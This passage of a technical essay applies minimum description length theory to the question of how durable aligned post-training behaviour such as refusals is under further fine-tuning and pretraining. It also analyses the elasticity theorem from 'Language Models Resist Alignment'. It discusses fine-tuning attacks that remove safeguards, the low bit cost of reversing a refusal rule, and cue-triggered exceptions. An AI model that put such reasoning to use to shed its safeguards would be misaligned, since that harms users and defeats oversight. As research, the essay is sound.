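# What description length theory predicts about how durable post-training is against pretraining

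## Background: compression, learning and the stages of training

Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle from statistics that treats learning as data compression. A learner that has found the regularities in some data can describe the data in fewer bits, so the saving in bits measures how much it has learned. The principle suits large language models well because their training loss is, up to a change of units, a count of bits.

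Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, which uses far less data, it learns to act as an assistant and to behave as the developer intends, for example by refusing harmful requests or not deceiving users. Later training often undoes this aligned behaviour. Some researchers think that minimum description length (MDL) explains why, and one group has used it to derive an "elasticity" theorem, according to which a fine-tuned model tends to return to its pretraining distribution when someone trains it further.

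### The stages of training

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next more probable. Pretraining applies this procedure to trillions of tokens of web text, code, mathematics and science. Midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining, applies it to selected, higher-quality data. Many developers then train the model on long documents so that it can handle longer inputs.

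Post-training starts from the resulting base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains on prompts paired with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. The older method trains a reward model on these comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) updates the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning (see the overview *Large Language Models*, 2026). Recent post-training often ends with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

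*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) published the data for every stage of training, which makes the drop in volume easy to see.

| Stage | Olmo 3 Think (7B) | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | about 100 billion tokens |
| Long-document stage | 50 billion tokens | about 214 billion tokens |
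| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 million examples | about 2.9 million examples |
| Preference training (DPO) | 200,000 pairs | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | 29,800 prompts |

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports 45 billion tokens of post-training for the Olmo 3 family, or one for every 130 tokens of pretraining. For SmolLM3, another open model, it reports 37.5 billion tokens of post-training and 8 trillion of pretraining, or about one for every 210. The size of midtraining varies more between developers. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes 1.2 trillion tokens of midtraining after 10.5 trillion of pretraining. The gap between pretraining and post-training is similar when measured in compute. For GPT-3 and the assistant that OpenAI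 built from it, *Large Language Models* gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining, 4.9 for SFT and 60 for preference training.

Only a small part of the post-training data concerns safety. Three safety datasets supply 89,642 (4 per cent) of the SFT examples and 11,881 (6 per cent) of the preference pairs for the Olmo 3 model in the table. If those SFT examples were of average length, they would make up about 0.03 per cent of all the tokens in the recipe. A behaviour's data weight is its share of all training data by volume. The 0.03 per cent figure is a rough estimate because the safety examples may not be of average length, web text also contains people declining requests, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining, which blurs the border between the stages.

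Fine-tuning need not change all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small add-on, the adapter. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a layer with a weight matrix $\theta_0$ of $k$ rows and $d$ columns turns its input $x$ into

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x,$$

where $\theta_A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, $\theta_B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $k$ or $d$. $\theta_B$ usually starts at zero, so at first the adapter has no effect. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 65,536. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports a reduction of up to 10,000 times in trainable parameters for GPT-3.

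Adapters matter for description length because they limit how much information fine-tuning can add. The capacity of a set of parameters is the number of bits of information they can store, so an adapter with $n$ parameters of 16 bits each has a capacity of at most $16n$ bits. This limit is often high. Even at rank 1, the smallest setting, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 3 million parameters, which can store up to 48 million bits, or 6 megabytes.

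### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 the small size of post-training datasets led to a hypothesis about what post-training does. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. Human raters judged the model's answers to 300 test prompts as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples showed the model how to refuse a toxic or malevolent request, but it responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

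Zhou and colleagues explained the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the many styles of text it has seen to use when it talks to people. They inferred that a rather small set of examples could be enough to tune a pretrained model.

Critics soon found tasks that did not fit the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared fine-tuning on the 1,000 LIMA examples with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task examples worked far better, so a thousand examples can evidently teach more than a chat style. The dispute was hard to settle because "knowledge" and "formats" had no agreed definition. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have since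 restated the hypothesis in terms of program length. The LIMA experiment also measured only how few examples could install a behaviour, not how durable the behaviour was, because nobody tried to remove it.

### Training loss as a code length

Suppose a sender wants to transmit text to a receiver as 0s and 1s, and both have the same language model. At some point the model assigns probability 1/2 to "Sure" as the next token, 1/4 to "Sorry" and 1/4 to "No". The sender can encode these as 0, 10 and 11 respectively. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where one ends. The codewords are 1, 2 and 2 bits long, and each length equals $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the token's probability.

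The sender could not shorten one of these codewords without lengthening another. A codeword of length $L$ uses up every longer string that begins with it, which is a fraction $2^{-L}$ of all the strings available, and these fractions cannot add up to more than 1. This limit is called the Kraft inequality. In the example the fractions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which already add up to 1. Code lengths therefore correspond to probabilities, and Grünwald calls this correspondence the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Every probability distribution has a code with lengths $-\log_2 p$, rounded up to whole bits, and every such code defines a distribution. If the data follow the distribution, no other code is shorter on average.

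For a longer text the bits add up. Take the three-token reply "I cannot help", with made-up probabilities for a model before and after fine-tuning on refusals:

| Token | Probability before | Bits before | Probability after | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/8 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| cannot | 1/4 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| help | 1/2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Whole reply | 1/64 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

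Fractions of a bit do no harm, because a sender who encodes the whole text at once loses at most one bit to rounding.

A language model's training loss, its cross-entropy, is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens in the text, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token. Dividing the loss by $\ln 2$, about 0.693, gives bits per token. Instella-MoE's loss was roughly 1.7 at the end of pretraining, or about 2.5 bits per token. A fixed-length code, which uses no information about language, would need 17 bits for each token from the model's vocabulary of 128,896.

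### Two-part and prequential codes

In the example the receiver already had the model. If the receiver does not, the sender has to transmit that too. A two-part code first describes a model $M$ and then describes the data $D$ with the model's help, at a total cost of

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

MDL selects the model with the smallest total description length. Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with curves through a set of points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode in the second part. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but its coefficients take more bits to describe than the errors they remove. A polynomial of intermediate degree gives the smallest total.

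For a neural network, $L(D \mid M)$ is the training loss, summed over the data and expressed in bits. $L(M)$ is harder to define. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, write it as $-\log_2$ of the probability that an agreed prior assigns to the weights. The parties have great freedom in choosing that prior, and the choice can greatly change how many bits the same weights take, so a figure for "the bits in a model" means little unless one knows which prior was used.

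The prequential code avoids describing the weights at all. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on the architecture, the initial weights and the training procedure. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the untrained model. Once the receiver has decoded it, both train on that batch, obtain identical models, and use them for the second batch, and so on to the end:

$$L_{\text{preq}}(D) = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} -\log_2 p_{\theta_t}(D_{t+1}),$$

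where $D_1, \dots, D_K$ are the batches and $\theta_t$ are the weights after training on the first $t$ of them. The receiver ends up with both the data and the trained model, although no weight ever crossed the channel.

Suppose three batches take 100, 60 and 40 bits to encode as they arrive, and the final model could encode all three in 90 bits. The prequential code length is the total, 200 bits. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call the 110-bit difference the regret, and interpret it as the extra code length due to having to learn the model. They prove that when the network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on one measure of the trained weights' description length. Large language models don't fit their data nearly that closely in pretraining, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

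Pretraining is close to a prequential code if each text appears only once, because training computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights. Instella-MoE's loss fell to 1.7 nats per token from higher values, so encoding its 7.1 trillion tokens this way takes at least 17 trillion bits, or about 2 terabytes. Most of those bits encode the unpredictable part of the text and never become part of the model.

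In fine-tuning, if the sender and receiver both already have the pretrained model, the sender only has to transmit what is new. This can take a tiny fraction of the bits needed to send the whole model.

### Kolmogorov complexity and why measurements are upper bounds

One way to try to avoid choosing a code is to allow every possible one. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. Grünwald gives the example of a string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001, which a one-line program can print. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence, because the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the data, but for short data that constant can dominate the result.

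No algorithm can compute this quantity for every object. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop (the halting problem). Researchers can search within a cap on running time and memory, and as Shaw and colleagues note, the shortest length found falls towards the true value as the cap rises. However, there is no general way to confirm that it has reached that value.

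Finding one working program, however, proves that the complexity is no greater than the program's length, so every measured value is an upper bound. The weights of Olmo 3 7B, at 16 bits each, take up about 112 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed them with ordinary zip and saved 20.5 per cent, which lowers the bound to about 89 billion bits. A better method might lower it further.

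The reversal length of a behaviour is the number of bits needed to describe the change that removes it, given the current model. Attacks can only put an upper bound on this length, which matters for safety. If an attack succeeds with a small adapter, the reversal length is at most the size of that adapter. But even a hundred failed attacks do not show that the reversal length is high, because there may be a change with a shorter description that nobody has tried.

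### Three kinds of later training

A behaviour's durability is how much further training of a given kind it survives, and this varies greatly with the kind. In benign fine-tuning, someone adapts the model to a task, such as summarising contracts, and any damage to aligned behaviour is a side effect. In a fine-tuning attack, someone chooses data to remove the model's safeguards, so even a short run trains directly against the behaviour. Continued pretraining trains the model on general text again. Little of that text directly opposes the behaviour, but there may be hundreds of billions of tokens of it.

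Continued pretraining lowered Instella-MoE's performance during its development, though on a skill rather than an aligned behaviour. When Liu and colleagues trained the model on about 194 billion tokens of mostly long documents, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 77.1 to 62.8, even though the mixture included data meant to limit forgetting. A further stage of about 20 billion tokens, rich in mathematics and code, raised the score to 81.5, while a more general mixture raised it only to 64.5. We cannot tell from these scores whether the model had lost the skill or the skill had only become harder to elicit, because the mixture rich in mathematics also taught the subject afresh, partly with synthetic problems in the style of the test.

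More training also does not always erode earlier behaviour, so the amount of training alone evidently does not determine whether a behaviour survives. When Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter model from 750 steps to 2,300, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category.

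The amount of data that taught a behaviour, the number of bits it occupies in the model, and the effort needed to reverse it are easily confused, but they can differ widely. A behaviour that occupies many bits may take little effort to reverse, just as a short command can delete a long file. LIMA's 13 examples are evidence about the amount of data, and an adapter's size limits the bits that fine-tuning can add, but only an attempt to remove the behaviour tests how hard it is to reverse. The remaining question is whether we can use code lengths to estimate how much data, or how much capacity, a behaviour needs in order to last.

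## What a two-part code predicts about keeping or losing a behaviour

A two-part code treats a behaviour as a rule that takes some bits to describe and saves bits on each example that follows it, so we can calculate whether keeping the rule saves bits overall. Later data can raise or lower that net saving. The predictions below follow from the definition of the code, not from experiments, and the numbers are made up to keep the sums easy.

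### When a rule is worth its bits

Suppose a developer adds $n$ examples of an aligned behaviour, such as declining harmful requests, to a model's training data. Describing the rule takes $K$ bits on top of the rest of the model, and the rule makes each example $s$ bits shorter to encode. Adding it changes the total description length by $K - ns$, so the shortest code includes the rule if

$$ns > K.$$

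If a rule takes $K = 1{,}000$ bits to encode and saves $s = 2$ bits per example, it makes the right reply in each example four times as probable. After 500 examples, the rule has saved as many bits as it took to encode. After 10,000, it has saved 20,000 bits, a net saving of 19,000.

$K$ depends on what the model already contains. If the model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, a rule for declining the harmful ones can be short. Otherwise, the rule must also describe that distinction. In the earlier "I cannot help" example, fine-tuning saved about 5.5 bits on the reply. At that rate, the 13 refusals in the LIMA dataset would save about 70 bits, so a rule for refusing would shorten the total code only if it took fewer bits than that. A rule of that length might be enough to link two things the model had learned in pretraining, but it could hardly define "harmful" from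 scratch.

### Joint codes and sequential learners

Now suppose the developer, or someone else, adds $m$ contrary examples, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The rule makes each of these $c$ bits longer. A joint code compresses the data of every stage together, so keeping the rule changes the total by $K - ns + mc$. The joint code drops the rule only when

$$mc > ns - K.$$

With the numbers above and $c = 2$, that takes more than 9,500 contrary examples.

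Fine-tuning usually works differently. A sequential learner starts from its current weights and sees only the newest data, so the 20,000 bits that the rule saves on the old examples no longer enter the sum. What matters is whether the savings on the new data exceed the rule's reversal length. Because this length acts as a price here, reversal cost is a better name for it. If the reversal cost is $R$, removing the rule pays when

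$$mc > R.$$

With $R = 100$, about 50 contrary examples are enough. Neither $n$ nor $s$ appears in this inequality, so the number depends on the code length of the reversal and not on how much data the model learned the rule from.

| Examples that taught the rule | Contrary examples needed, joint code | Contrary examples needed, sequential learner |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 50 |
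| 1,000,000 | 999,500 | 50 |

After 60 contrary examples, the sequential learner can use 100 bits to save 120, a net saving of 20 bits on the data it sees, but the old examples now take 20,000 more bits to encode. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (He and Lin, 2020) defines forgetting as the extra bits needed to encode old data after the weights change. He and Lin showed an image-generating network the handwritten digits 0 to 9, one digit at a time. Two methods that trained on all the digits so far forgot almost nothing, while a network that trained only on the current digit forgot the most.

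A rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe might take only 100 to remove, because the change may only have to identify the rule, much as deleting a long file only requires its name. If a model contained 1,024 separate rules, 10 bits would be enough to pick one out. Real networks may not store behaviours as separate rules, in which case removal would take more bits. Removal could also take fewer bits than an estimate based on the current weights, because someone who still has the base model can restore it with a very short instruction, although this also discards the rest of post-training.

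The nearest published counterpart to reversal cost comes from research on transfer learning, which studies how training on one task helps with another. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, define a distance between tasks that can depend on direction, because going from the first task to the second may be easier than going back. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) describes this distance as the extra structure needed for the second task, given a solution to the first. Reversal cost is a distance of this kind, from the aligned behaviour to its opposite. Achille and colleagues found that their distance correlated with how easily an image classifier could move to a new task. They also point out that two tasks can be close even when ordinary training fails to get from one to the other.

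Much of the later training barely conflicts with the rule. If the rule adds only 0.01 bits to the code for each new example, removing it shortens the total code after 10,000 examples instead of 50. If it adds nothing, removing it never shortens the code, however long the training lasts. A model with room for everything should therefore keep a behaviour through any amount of neutral data, whereas the elasticity theorem predicts that it will not.

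### Why the order of the data matters

Seeing data in sequence does not by itself make a learner forget. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and multiplies it by the probability that the hypothesis gives to each example. In bits, this means adding code lengths, and the order doesn't affect the total. As Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, a learner can use the resulting probabilities, the posterior, as the prior for the next stage. It then reaches the same posterior as a learner that sees all the data at once, without seeing the old data again.

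In the running example, the posterior after the first stage favours the rule by 19,000 bits, and each contrary example reduces that lead by 2 bits. The Bayesian learner therefore also needs 9,500 contrary examples to erase the lead. A single set of weights contains the rule but records little about how many examples supported it, so it protects the rule much less against contrary examples.

A model with one adjustable number, adapted from an example by Kessler and colleagues, illustrates the difference. Suppose the data are 10,000 observations of −1 followed by 50 of +1. A Bayesian learner with a nearly flat prior estimates their average, −0.99, regardless of their order. Gradient descent on the squared error, with a fixed step size, might move the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation. The estimate would then reach −1 in the first stage and +0.99 by the end of the second.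 With the order reversed, it would end at −1.

If the step size shrank in inverse proportion to the number of observations so far, gradient descent would compute the running average here, and the order of the observations would not matter. A fixed step size, or one that a developer resets at the start of each stage, gives the newest data more weight.

For larger models, Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, gives a formula for the effect of order. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the losses on two tasks, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be their Hessians, the matrices that describe how the gradients change as the weights move. One small step on each task, with step size $\eta$, leads to weights that differ between the two orders by approximately

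$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 \left(H_B g_A - H_A g_B\right).$$

Kwapong then trained small networks on pairs of image-classification tasks. The loss of performance on the first task almost exactly matched the difference between the two training orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. As Kwapong says, the setup nearly guarantees this match, because a network that learns a task last ends near its best performance on it. The experiment is more useful for showing the size of the effect. In one run, accuracy on the old task fell from 99 per cent to about 16 per cent as the network learned the new one.

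The total length of a prequential code likewise depends on the order of the data when the predictions come from a network trained by gradient descent, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Order makes no difference to the total if each prediction comes from a Bayesian posterior.

Kessler and colleagues tested whether a neural network could avoid forgetting by using its posterior after each task as the prior for the next. The network had ten hidden units and learned five simple classification tasks. They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which researchers regard as the gold standard, and fitted a distribution to the samples to serve as the next prior. The network still forgot, although it classified every test example correctly when trained on all five tasks together. The fitted distribution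 had lost regions of weight space that mattered for the next task. A language model has far more weights, so carrying its posterior forward is unlikely to be easy.

Gradient descent also departs from the derivation because standard training maximises only the fit to the data, as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning checks whether the bits saved on the examples have reached the 100 bits needed to encode the reversal. Training might remove the rule after fewer than 50 examples, or take many more because it fails to find the short change. The derivation is therefore a better guide to what the number of examples should depend on than to the number itself.

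### Exceptions that let both behaviours survive

So far the rule has either stayed or gone, but a code can also add an exception. Suppose a cue separates the two datasets, such as a heading that appears only on the contrary examples, and that describing "follow the rule unless this heading appears" takes another 200 bits. The joint code now has three options:

| Option | Change in total length, in bits | With 50 contrary examples | With 1,000 | With 20,000 |
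|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule without exception | $-19{,}000 + 2m$ | −18,900 | −17,000 | +21,000 |
| Rule with exception | $-18{,}800$ | −18,800 | −18,800 | −18,800 |

With up to 100 contrary examples, the joint code is shortest if it leaves the rule alone and encodes the errors. Beyond 100, the shortest code adds the exception and keeps both behaviours, however many contrary examples follow. Dropping the rule would give a shorter code only if the exception took more than the 19,000 bits that the rule saves overall.

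A sequential learner gains less by adding the exception. All of its new data carry the heading, so removing the rule and adding the exception fit those data equally well. Removal takes 100 bits to encode and the exception takes 200, so the shorter change destroys the old behaviour. If the exception took only 60 bits, it would be the shorter change, and the old behaviour would survive wherever the heading was absent. Fine-tuning on data in a distinctive format may therefore do less damage than fine-tuning on data that resemble ordinary requests.

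Forgetting can happen even with exact Bayesian updating if the model has no way to represent an exception. Kessler and colleagues fitted a model with a single mean to a series of observations that switched from around −1 to around +1 halfway through. The estimated mean moved to the average of the whole series, which fits neither half.

Kwapong's experiments suggest how much a cue can help. When all tasks shared the same two outputs, learning a second pair of handwritten digits lowered accuracy on the first pair by an average of 35 percentage points. The average drop was 1.3 points when each task had its own two outputs. Separate outputs work like a cue that adds nothing to the description length, but they also give each task some weights of its own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cue.

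### What goes first when capacity runs out

Without a limit on the size of the model, the shortest code includes every regularity that saves more bits than it takes to describe. With a limit, they may not all fit, and priority goes to those that save the most bits per bit of description. The aligned rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves 20,000, or 20 per bit of description. Suppose a regularity from pretraining takes 100,000 bits to describe and saves only 0.01 bits each time it applies, but applies a billion times. It saves 10 million bits in total, or 100 per bit of description.

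| Regularity | Cost in bits | Total saving in bits | Saving per bit spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned rule | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 |
| Pretraining regularity | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 |

If the model cannot hold both the aligned rule and the pretraining regularity, it drops the aligned rule, even though no example contradicts it. The aligned rule would match the pretraining regularity if it had 50,000 supporting examples instead of 10,000, or a description of 200 bits instead of 1,000.

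The aligned rule is more vulnerable during continued pretraining. The pretraining regularity still helps compress general text, but the aligned rule may help with almost none of it, so for a sequential learner the rule currently saves close to nothing per bit used to store it. If the model has no spare capacity, any new regularity could displace the rule.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, study this competition for facts. They compare a model of limited capacity to a knapsack that someone fills with the items of highest value per unit of weight. Suppose the best achievable loss on web text falls with capacity $B$ as $C + A B^{-\alpha}$, where $C$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. One more bit of capacity then lowers the web loss by $\alpha A B^{-\alpha-1}$. Spending the bit on a fact lowers the expected loss in proportion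 to how often the fact comes up. If web text makes up nearly all the data, a fact is worth storing only when its frequency $f$ satisfies

$$f > \alpha A B^{-\alpha - 1}.$$

Below this threshold, a model uses its capacity best by storing none of the fact, so learning is abrupt. Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with made-up biographies. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25 per cent or less of the data, and accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The threshold frequency fell as model size increased, with a measured exponent of 1.15, roughly matching the predicted 1.28.

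Removing data could even improve accuracy, which rose from near zero to 37 per cent when the researchers kept half of a larger set of biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often. Rewriting facts in a compact form had a similar effect. If aligned behaviour works the same way, it should last better when trained on many demonstrations of one simple principle than on the same volume of data spread over many unrelated rules.

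Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* by treating the language model as the first part of a two-part code. In their experiments, small models learned only the most frequent facts, and larger models also learned rarer ones. Both studies support the idea that frequency helps determine what a model of limited capacity learns. However, they tested which facts a model learns when trained on mixed data, not which behaviours it loses in a later stage of training.

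### Effective complexity in place of parameter count

The derivation treats $K$ as known and does not say how many bits a behaviour occupies in a neural network. Classical MDL theory uses about $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits to describe a model's $d$ adjustable parameters after $n$ examples. This number grows with $n$ because more data justify specifying each parameter more precisely. The formula assumes that every change in the parameters changes the model's predictions. In neural networks, many changes make no difference, because one weight can compensate for another or have no effect.

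Singular learning theory deals with such models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use it to extend MDL to neural networks. They start from the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best. A large volume means that a rough description of the parameters is good enough, so the description can be short. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. With the tolerance set to about $1/n$, the cost becomes

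$$\lambda \log_2 n$$

bits, apart from smaller terms. For a classical model $\lambda$ equals $d/2$, and for a singular model it can be much lower.

Suppose a model has two parameters and about a million examples, so that $\log_2 n$ is about 20. If both parameters matter in the ordinary way, $\lambda$ is 1 and specifying the parameters takes about 20 bits. If one has no effect, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and it takes about 10 bits. Urdshals and colleagues also give a more complicated case where $\lambda$ is 1/4, which would take about 5 bits.

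In the keep-or-drop inequality, a behaviour that involves a million weights may therefore have a $K$ far below a million bits. $K$ also grows slowly with the amount of data. A rule with a learning coefficient of 75 takes about 1,000 bits to describe after 10,000 examples and 1,500 after a million. The number of bits it saves grows a hundredfold over the same range, so more data still strengthens the case for keeping it.

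The theorem assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly, and neither assumption holds for language models. Urdshals and colleagues therefore tested the idea on the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by a set amount. Over much of training, the precision the models needed rose linearly with the estimated learning coefficient. They caution that the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

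Even a perfect estimate of $\lambda$ would be little help in predicting how hard a behaviour is to reverse. Rounding changes all the weights slightly without targeting any particular behaviour, while a fine-tuning attack moves them in a direction the attacker chooses. A behaviour might therefore survive coarse rounding even though the change that removes it has a short description.

### Compression does not guarantee generalisation

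The shortest code for the training examples may not contain the rule the developer intended. Suppose all 10,000 refusals answer requests that contain one of a few dangerous words. "Decline requests with these words" might take 600 bits to describe, and "decline harmful requests" 1,000. Both rules save 20,000 bits on the examples, so the shortest code uses the list of words, and the model complies with harmful requests that avoid those words. Adding more than 200 refusals of such requests would make the intended rule the better choice, because only that rule would save 2 bits on each. Adding more refusals of requests that contain the words would not, because both rules save the same amount on those.

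Some evidence links compression to generalisation when the new data resemble the old. Yang and colleagues define regret as the extra code length due to learning. They found that it had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance on two sets of images, but the test images came from the same source as the training images. Grünwald defends the preference for short descriptions as a sensible strategy when data are limited, not as a claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

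Training may also miss the shortest solution. Shaw and colleagues hand-built a compact Transformer that generalised well on an algorithmic task, and their description-length objective favoured it, but standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find it.

Average code length can also hide the failures that matter most for safety. Donoway and colleagues show that what a model learns about rare inputs contributes little to its expected generalisation. If one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous and the model's code for the right reply to it becomes 5 bits longer, the average rises by only 0.00005 bits per prompt, which a developer who watched only the average loss would not notice.

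### Predictions to test

| Situation | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on old and new data together | The behaviour survives until the contrary examples outweigh its net saving, so more supporting data make it more durable | A few contrary examples remove a behaviour that many examples in the same mixture support |
| Fine-tuning on contrary data alone | The number of examples needed depends on the reversal cost, not on how much data taught the behaviour | The number needed grows in proportion to the original data |
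| Further training on neutral data | The behaviour survives if the model has spare capacity | The behaviour disappears despite ample spare capacity |
| New data with an easily recognised cue | Joint training keeps both behaviours; fine-tuning on the new data alone keeps the old one only if an exception is cheaper than removal | Joint training loses a well-supported behaviour despite the cue |
| A model close to its capacity | Behaviours that save the fewest bits per bit spent go first | Losses bear no relation to how often a behaviour is useful or how many bits it occupies |
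| The same data in a different order | Gradient descent favours the newest data | The final behaviour is the same in every order |

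## The elasticity theorem and what its proof shows

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use data compression in *Language Models Resist Alignment* to argue that aligned behaviour is fragile because alignment data are scarce. According to their elasticity theorem, training on new data disturbs a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, so the fit to a small alignment dataset worsens far more than the fit to a huge pretraining corpus. The paper appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and the blog post *ACL 2025 Best Paper* lists it among the conference's best.

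The inverse proportion is correct, and a simpler argument than the published proof supports it. But the proof contains an error that reverses the direction of the effect, and the theorem describes a joint code for all the data, whereas developers train models in stages.

### From datasets to trees

The theory represents each dataset as a token tree. For simplicity, every token is a 0 or a 1, so a response is a path that goes left or right at each token. The end of each path holds the probability of that response in the dataset, and every other node holds the sum of the probabilities directly below it.

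A model of finite size cannot learn a tree of unlimited depth, so Ji and colleagues assume that it learns the top $d$ layers perfectly and that $d$ grows with the size of the model. Their compression scheme first prunes everything below layer $d$, then applies Huffman coding, which gives shorter codewords to more probable responses. It splits responses longer than $d$ tokens into pieces and encodes each piece separately.

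Suppose the pretraining data contain only the responses 00, 01, 10 and 11, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Huffman coding gives them codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, an average of 1.75. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, here 1.75/2, or 0.875.

To compress several datasets together, the theory averages their trees, weighting each by its volume. If there is ten times as much pretraining data as alignment data, and the alignment data favour the opposite responses, the probabilities become:

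| Response | Pretraining data | Alignment data | Mixture | Bits under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.466 | 1.10 |
| 01 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.239 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.136 | 2.87 |
| 11 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.159 | 2.65 |

Each dataset would take 1.75 bits per response on average with its own code. With one code shared across the mixture, a pretraining response takes 1.76 bits on average and an alignment response takes 2.44. The shared code fits the larger pretraining dataset much better, and the theorem starts from this imbalance.

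Model size enters the theory only through $d$, which is the same for every dataset. The theory therefore leaves out the limit on capacity described in the previous section, which makes a full model drop the regularities that save the fewest bits. The only tradeoff between datasets here is that probabilities must add up to 1, so giving more probability to one dataset leaves less for the others.

### The theorem

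Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ the new data, which Ji and colleagues call the perturbation. Two ratios describe their volumes:

$$k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

The theorem assumes that $k$ is very large and $l$ very small. For Olmo 3, $k$ is about 130 if all the post-training data count as alignment data, and it would be in the thousands if only the safety examples counted.

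The theorem compares datasets using a normalised compression rate. If a pruned tree has $M$ equally probable leaves, each takes $\log M$ to encode. The latest version of the paper, from 2025, subtracts $\log M$ from the actual code length, so a lower normalised rate means better compression.

The proof then describes each leaf by its mass, which is its probability multiplied by $M$. The average mass is 1, and a response with mass 3 is three times as probable as the average response. Ji and colleagues assume that the masses in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Its density for a mass $x$ is

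$$\frac{\alpha c^{\alpha}}{x^{\alpha+1}} \quad \text{for } x \geq c,$$

where $c$ is the smallest possible mass and a larger $\alpha$ means a thinner tail. All three datasets share the same $\alpha$ and $c$. Their masses are also independent, so knowing how common a response is in one dataset tells us nothing about how common it is in another.

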